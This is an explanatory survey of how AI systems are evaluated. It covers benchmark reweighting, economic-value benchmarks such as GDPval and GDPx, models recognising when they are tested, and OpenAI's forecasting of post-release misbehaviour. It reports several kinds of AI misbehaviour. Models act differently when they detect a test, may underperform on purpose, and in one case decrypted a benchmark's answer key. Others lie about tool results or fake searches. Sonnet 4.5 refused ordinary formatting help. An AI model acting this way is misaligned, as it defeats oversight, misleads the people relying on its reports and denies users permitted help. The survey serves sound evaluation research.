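The calculation behind the translation app's error rates works for successes too, if evaluators know how often a system succeeds at each type of task:

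field success = Σ (success on type *t* × share of type *t* in the field), added up over all types *t*

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of clean tasks, which come with full instructions and the right files, and at 30% of messy ones. If 80% of a benchmark's tasks are clean, the agent scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. In an office where only 30% of the tasks are clean, it succeeds at 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%, so the benchmark score is 30 points too high for that office. If the two mixes of tasks were swapped, the score would be 30 points too low.

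The formula assumes that the agent succeeds at a given type of task at the same rate on the benchmark and in the field. This fails if the office judges work by a different standard, gives the agent different tools or has people who help it. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter in the office where 30% of tasks are clean.

| Conditions in the office | Clean tasks | Messy tasks | All tasks |
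|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the benchmark | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| A reviewer rejects half of the work that would have passed | 45% | 15% | 24% |
| The agent can't open the files for the messy tasks | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| A colleague's comments let the agent fix half of its failures | 95% | 65% | 74% |

Every row has the same mix of tasks, so correcting only for that mix would miss all of these differences. The same person is also often both a strict reviewer and a helpful colleague.

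Choosing the types of task is harder than doing the sum. METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete assumes that longer tasks are harder, which holds fairly well for programming. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents still cannot do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So sorting freelance projects by length and then applying the formula would give almost the same answer for any mix, however different the work.

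A benchmark may leave out some types of work. If it covers 80% of a job and the agent succeeds at 48% of the tasks in that part, the agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 38% to 58%. The formula can't narrow this range without a success rate for the other 20%.

### Benchmarks that copy paid work

Several newer benchmarks are meant to reduce these errors by using tasks much closer to paid work. One is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations in 9 industries. Domain experts write the tasks privately, which reduces the risk of leaks, and trained reviewers judge the results as a whole. According to the business site Under30CEO, the research firm SemiAnalysis has criticised GDPval for putting every necessary detail in the prompt. Experts agreed with one another on only 71% of the judgements in a sample of GDPval's tasks, and OpenAI's automated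 grader agreed with them about 5 percentage points less often.

The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which it compares models' work in pairs without showing which model produced it. It uses the results to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating ranks the models against each other but doesn't measure how much of their work a client would accept.

The Remote Labor Index measures acceptance directly. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work, comparing it with what the freelancer delivered. Fable 5 has the highest acceptance rate at 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5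 at 6.3%.

Scale AI reports that its judges agree 94.4% of the time, using a majority vote among three of them. This is weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems, because almost all the work is unacceptable, and judges who rejected everything without looking would agree every time.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would. It set the judge's threshold so that the results for four earlier models matched the 3.3% success rate from human judging. The automated judge was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was crude and malformed,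 which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It could help track which models are improving, but anyone who used it to estimate how much freelance work AI can do would be wrong by a factor of two or three. An automated judge that works on today's models may fail on the next ones, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

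AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, tests models on office work that arrives as a pile of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. It has 91 tasks in four projects, each simulating several weeks of work. At its launch in June 2026, the best model, Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable documents. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources, which a busy manager might also miss.

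By early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the updated ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1811. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 1796, with overlapping margins of error. Fable 5.1, a successor to the launch leader, was at 1669. The ratings show clear progress since the summer, but they don't show how far the share of fully completed tasks has risen above 3%.

SemiAnalysis released its own benchmark, GDPx, in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (*GDPx*, 2026) say they chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money soon, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model at launch scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead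 by the end of the month, despite being weak at software engineering.

A finance task on GDPx puts the agent in a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files, where it has to find the relevant facts itself. Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that, at launch, every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance. The overall score weights all eleven fields equally, so it is the reweighting formula with each share set to one eleventh. For a law firm, the relevant score was the 0% in law rather than the overall 12%.

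The fields average about 19 tasks each, so a single task is worth roughly half a point overall. Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 1.1 points at launch, or about two tasks. Safety filters also lowered some scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. With those fields left out, GPT-6 Astra rose from third place to first. The filtered score is right for an ordinary customer, who will run into the same filters, but too low for someone who wants to know what the model could do if a thief stole it or a developer removed the filters.

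Tamindir reports that the GDPx tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. If the start-ups also sell similar tasks to those companies, later models could improve on GDPx faster than they improve at the work it represents.

Even with more realistic tasks, these benchmarks give different impressions of how capable AI is. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, 3% on AA-Briefcase and about 40 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 55 fields. The last figure is inferred from OpenAI's announcement that its own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6, 13.1 points more than Fable 5. The three benchmarks differ in their tasks, their scoring and the help they give the agent, so none of these scores is the share of professional work that Fable 5 can do.

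### What still separates these benchmarks from a job

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark, APEX-Agents, for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But they say the tasks are still well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a profession's work from start to finish.

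The Remote Labor Index shows how this can happen even when every project is genuine. Scale AI and its partner started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. They also left out work that requires talking to clients, physical labour or long-term evaluation. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude projects where the client changes her mind halfway through or the brief makes sense only after a phone call. An agent that did well on the remaining projects might struggle with the excluded ones.

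AA-Briefcase comes closer to a continuous job, because its tasks share files and build on one another over several simulated weeks. Yet Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, without the agent's own earlier work. This could make scores too high, because an agent that misreads the sales figures in week two does not carry the mistake into week five, as an employee would. It could also make scores too low, because the agent cannot draw on what it learnt about the project in earlier tasks.

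All-or-nothing scoring can hide usefulness as well. A freelancer might take a floor plan that an agent got 80% right and finish it in an hour, but the plan would count as a failure on the Remote Labor Index. In other cases, checking and repairing the draft takes longer than starting over. To find out which is more common, researchers have to measure people working with the AI, as they did in the programmer trials.

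Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should do this routinely. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems scored well but had disappointing results in use, and they sort the causes into three types. Sometimes a convenient measure stands in for what people care about, as when an algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to represent how much care the patient needed. Sometimes a good average hides failure for particular groups. And sometimes evaluators measure how well people do with the AI today and assume that the benefit will last.

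Their alternative is to measure utility, which they define as a person's capability after using the system minus their capability before, recorded separately for different users, goals and settings. The result depends on which comparison is made. A trainee accountant might finish a report in two hours with AI and three without it. If after six months she needs four hours without it, the AI still helps her with each report, but her own skill has declined. A benchmark of finished reports would measure neither the time she saves nor the decline in her skill.

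Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that making a test harder does not turn the cost of care into a measure of need. They still think harder and fresher tests are worth having, though some critics would go further and say that better benchmarks can solve these problems. Mondal and Bhardwaj acknowledge that their own approach is expensive, and suggest using AI models to simulate users once researchers have calibrated the models against field data. They admit that the simulated users may share the blind spots of the system they are testing.

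Their evidence is narrower than the number of cases implies. The paper is about generative AI, but several of the cases involve older prediction software, such as a hospital system for detecting sepsis and COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal sentencing. A collection of failures also can't show how often good scores are misleading. All three of their groups describe ways a score can overstate a system's ability. None covers scores that are too low, as when an agent failed because its budget ran out at $30 or because a test expected a function with another name.

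## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

If a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test, correcting its score for leaked answers, strict graders or an unusual mix of tasks won't account for the difference. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to recognise a test, or its tendency to reason that it is in one.

Evaluation awareness can mean recognising an evaluation, putting that recognition into words or acting on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) draws this distinction for language models. Each needs its own measurement because one can occur without the others. A waiter, for example, might be able to pick out a food critic if his manager asked him to. He might tell a colleague about her and bring her a better piece of fish, but he could also bring the better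 fish without telling anyone.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognize a test is to show it the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench*, a newer benchmark by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) that builds on the study, reports that its best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

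For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

These scores depend on which questions the evaluators ask. A set of questions that suits one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues pick the best few of 20 questions for each model. On tasks from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the conversation came from.

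The choice of real conversations also matters. In a comparison of six models, all six rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, so a model may be reacting partly to another model's style. It may also be reacting to format. About three quarters of the test transcripts are chats, many of them short questions, while 44% of the real ones show agents at work, mostly on code. A model that labeled every quiz question a test would therefore do better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a study of 37 open-weight models in which recognition of tests varied largely with the benchmark's format.

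Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound, because a model that can't sort the transcripts when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### Cues in the task and cues in the setting

A model might recognise a test because the task is unusual or because the setting is unconvincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate these two causes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, wanted to know whether a model would sabotage safety research if an AI company used it as a research assistant. In the test, a second model simulated the users and the output of the computer tools.

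To check the simulation, they summarised tasks from records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Three Claude models were shown pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to say which was the test. Two did worse than chance, and the third, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even the 62% may partly reflect differences in style.

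The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions. Their explanations often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. A better simulation can't remove that cue, because companies probably don't yet use models in many of the situations that worry evaluators. Souly and colleagues point out that the cue would do little harm if real requests of the same kind made the model equally suspicious.

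### What models write unprompted

Evaluators usually measure spontaneous awareness by having another model search the transcripts for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In AISI's scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The models often raised the possibility and then continued as if the situation were real.

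Such remarks can become more common during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It documents a rise during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Heidari and colleagues summarise the study as finding a large rise after training that aimed only to improve ability, with no training against scheming. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic, that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. AISI's figures for the same model differ, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenarios and on what counts as a mention.

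A model may be aware that it is being tested without saying so. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in AISI's scenarios, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. Li and colleagues report that models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, so they treat spontaneous mentions as a lower bound on awareness.

Heidari and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They started with 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the other party as a real user or an evaluator, and found the pattern of activity that separated the two. In each model's most informative layer, this pattern also distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7, while random patterns stayed near 0.5. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the honesty benchmark expressed no awareness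 of being tested.

The internal pattern was also little better than a random one at predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The pattern shows that the model contains information that could distinguish tests from real use, but not that the model uses that information.

Even counting how often models mention being tested is hard, because the result depends on the grading instructions. Heidari and colleagues scored the same outputs with two sets of instructions. Among outputs from the instruction-trained versions of the Olmo 3 model, 3–6% counted as showing awareness under the strict instructions and 57–67% under the loose ones. The researchers read 80 outputs, drawn from four models, that were flagged only under the loose instructions, and found explicit talk of evaluation in just four of the outputs. Most of the others contained ordinary reasoning about the assigned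 role, such as how a supermarket manager should explain a closure.

The rate at which a model mentions tests also needs a baseline, because models sometimes mention tests in real conversations. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for the company's open-weight model, Beam. A grader model counted mentions of tests in Beam's safety tests and in its answers to prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to trick the model into breaking its safety rules.

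This is partial evidence that those tests are realistic. The WildChat prompts come from users of another company's chatbot, so they may not resemble what Beam's users will ask. OpenAI, by contrast, has compared tests and simulations with its own production traffic. Reflection AI also warns that a lack of mentions is not evidence that Beam is unaware of being tested.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

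To show that awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and hold everything else fixed. One method is to add or remove a remark about testing in the model's written reasoning, then let the model continue. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule. Some of the improvement they measured after training models not to scheme may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

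Other studies have found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model does what it is asked depending on whether it seems to be observed. Only five of the models had a gap above 1%.

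The results may conflict partly because a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 harmful requests through Qwen3-32B 500 times each and sorted the answers by what the model wrote about testing in its reasoning.

| What the reasoning suggested | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
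| The user is testing the model's abilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing the model's safety | 79.8% |

An alarming request could cause both the suspicion and the refusal, but when Zhuang and Aranguri compared answers to the same requests, the refusal rates for the two kinds of suspicion still differed by 32.1 percentage points. They also inserted remarks into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. The refusal rate was 21.9 points higher after a remark about testing the ability to refuse than after one about testing the ability to follow complex instructions. They had picked the 55 requests that provoked the most suspicion, so the study shows that the effect exists in this model but not how common it is.

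Awareness of being tested may also change a model's behavior without the model mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and Heidari and colleagues both cite an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test.

### Claims about ability

A success still shows that the model can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test. A model doesn't seem to need that awareness to get a high score. In a DNA-design test in the Beam report, Inkling 1T searched its environment for information about the grading, while GLM-5.2 hardly discussed grading, and both succeeded every time. Beam also searched, and succeeded in 82% of attempts. None of the searches found anything that helped. For some tests of ability, evaluators can tell the agent about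 the test, as the CRUX project did.

Failures are harder to interpret, because a low score on a test of a dangerous skill could come from a weak model or from a strong one that is deliberately underperforming.

Recognising a test can also occasionally produce a false success. Heidari and colleagues describe two cases from Claude Opus 4.6's run on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 difficult web searches. After ordinary searching failed, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried this 16 more times without success. The two successes show a real ability, though not the one BrowseComp is meant to measure. They could have added at most 0.16 percentage points to the score.

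### Claims about behaviour

Claims about how a model tends to behave are much more vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a model acts badly in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see bad behaviour in only 0.2 × 10% = 2% of runs.

Testers could discard the runs in which the model seems aware of the test, as Reflection AI did in its audits of Beam for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. But if the invented model mentions the test in only 20% of runs, discarding those raises the measured rate to just 2.5%. The model also recognised the test in another 60% of runs, which stay in because nothing in them shows that it did.

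If the model recognised every test, a perfect record would be equally likely whether the model always behaves well or does so only when tested. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the record would not help distinguish the two cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

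In AISI's case study, Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they accept that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. Their result is evidence that the models would not sabotage research if they suspected a test, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would behave if they were confident of not being caught.

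A model can still behave the same way in a recognisable test as in real use. Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in AISI's test scenarios. It also refused a real request from AISI staff for help formatting the descriptions of those scenarios.

Detecting a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has detected a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. The test then overstates the risk if the model can reliably tell simulations from real systems, but the same behaviour could do real harm if the model sometimes mistakes a real system for a simulation.

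## Can behaviour after release be forecast before release?

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. Such a test can also support claims about how often a behaviour occurs, because it contains mundane and alarming requests in roughly the proportions that users send them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind, called deployment simulation, to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. The researchers work for OpenAI and used its private conversations, so nobody outside the company can check the figures.

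### Replaying conversations with a new model

The procedure has five steps. The researchers first sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for a pasta recipe and then asked it to halve the recipe. If the second message were sampled, the researchers would keep both requests and the current model's original recipe.

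The model awaiting release then writes the next reply. In the third step, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, finalise the grading instructions for each, and have a grader model measure the share of replies that show each behaviour. These rates are the forecasts. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the model's replies to real users.

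Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X continues conversations that people had with model Y. The rate of behaviour *c* in that simulation is r_c(X → Y), and its real rate once people are using X is r_c(X). The forecast for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2, is therefore r_c(5.4 → 5.2), and it should come close to r_c(5.4). The researchers measure the miss as a ratio:

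multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ real rate) and (real rate ÷ forecast)

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 2 whether the real rate turns out to be 5 or 20. (The researchers add half a case to each count and one to the number of replies, so that they never divide by zero.)

Because the grader stays the same, the forecast predicts what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it will do so before and after release, and a forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

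The simulation also covers only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model's answers. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not improve the estimates much.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and nine involved misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results. The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

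### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding on a release may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For nine kinds of content, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used that consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

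Three of the misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. This weakness accounts for much of the gap between the two methods. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. On the 14 smaller changes, where a wrong forecast does a developer less harm, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

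The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. A forecaster who simply copied GPT-5.2's real rates as the predictions for GPT-5.4 would also have had a median error of about 1.5, and a correlation of 0.87. For the same model, the simulation's correlation was 0.88. (These three figures are calculated from the rates in the paper.)

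The simulation and the copied rates each did well on some behaviours and badly on others, but not on the same ones. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
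| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But its forecast rate was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled.

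For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the counts they later observed:

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked and K is the number of those replies that showed the behaviour. A lower loss is better. Errors on common behaviours affect the loss most. For example, the forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low and the forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, but the error on fabricated facts adds roughly 40 times as much to the loss.

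Before GPT-5.4 came out, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, mainly because of fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The researchers also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat Challenging Prompts. The table gives the p-values, the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

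| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After later corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release supported neither hypothesis. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they could not have tuned the simulation to fit them. OpenAI's post calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning the revision, though the paper explains it fully.

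Williams and colleagues later found two mistakes. One had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts too weak, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both had made the simulation look better than it should have. Because the team corrected them after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation.

The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and before release nobody knows which ones those will be. Yet such a forecast never gives a developer any warning. With the simulation, OpenAI would have been warned about GPT-5.4's lies about tools, but falsely reassured about calculator hacking.

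There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour before release. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, but the researchers showed this only after they knew the behaviour existed. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Their sample was large enough to detect any kind that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, provided the audit recognised it.

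### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the real product, for instance in how its search tool works. It can also miss because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by having GPT-5.4 continue its own users' conversations, which gives r_c(5.4 → 5.4). The conversations then match real use, so any remaining gap from the real rate comes from the replay. The gap between r_c(5.4 → 5.4) and r_c(5.4 → 5.2) comes from the change in conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

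r_c(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r_c(5.4) = [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r_c(5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r_c(5.4 → 5.4)]

Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 40 per 100,000, and replaying the new conversations gives 10 while replaying the old ones gives 20. Replay reduces the rate to a quarter of its real value, but using older conversations doubles it, so the forecast of 20 is half the real rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, a forecast can look good by luck.

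Most of the largest errors came from the replay, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. A later forecast could test that. A developer could also catch some faults before a release by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the result with that model's known rates.

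Changes in what people ask may be harder to deal with. The median behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions could explain part of that. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling the most recent conversations may be better than sampling a long stretch of them. That would not help with a product that lets people do something new, such as have a model manage their bank accounts. The three forecasts were for fairly similar chat models, so they provide little evidence about such a change.

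### Tests that look like use

To see whether replayed conversations look like tests, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the replayed conversations. GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it misclassified often involved people doing homework or trying out the model.

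The researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight in what the model wrote while it worked, and found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from the traditional tests. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure of evaluation awareness. This comparison was somewhat easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue another model's conversations, and a change of style partway through could suggest to it that it is being tested.

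Replay can't test a model in situations that no user has yet put it in, so evaluators still have to write scenarios for those. Anthropic also uses the phrase "simulated deployments", but for scenarios its researchers invent, in which an agent could do harm. They run these in Petri, a tool that uses one model to simulate the user and environment for the model being tested.

Such scenarios are much easier to tell from real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models one Petri transcript and one real one and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the Petri transcript 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time. A model that could not tell the two apart would choose it 50% of the time. When the simulating model drafted several versions of each step and improved them with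 criticism from a copy of the model under test, the figures rose to 26% and 6%.

The change also affected what the audits found. In the original scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 tended to face openly harmful requests and refuse them. In the more realistic ones, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

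A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, and their results depend on files and online services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that evaluators want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model supply the tools' responses.

They tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to online services.

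That is almost exactly chance, but GPT-5.4 also ran the tool simulator, and a different judge might notice things it misses. The original session is also less useful when the new model departs from the old one's path, and evaluators would often most want to see those sessions. Better evidence comes from having GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions, which produced simulated rates of misalignment close to the real ones. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour.

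### A version outsiders can run

Most evaluators have no access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat version was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than guessing, but not reliable enough for a regulator choosing between two products.

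In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts from public chat data had errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools, as for other behaviours. The forecasts used WildChat conversations, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, when few people used chatbots for long jobs involving tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

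Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to spot misalignment. In the main study, hiding this reasoning from them raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation is that WildChat measures something that also matters in the high-stakes scenarios Petri was built for. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults such as overconfidence may drive both scores. They warn that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

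OpenAI says it has used findings from the method in release decisions but gives no example. No other developer appears to have published a replication, which would be valuable because another company's conversations and graders could fail in different ways.

### Learning from live users

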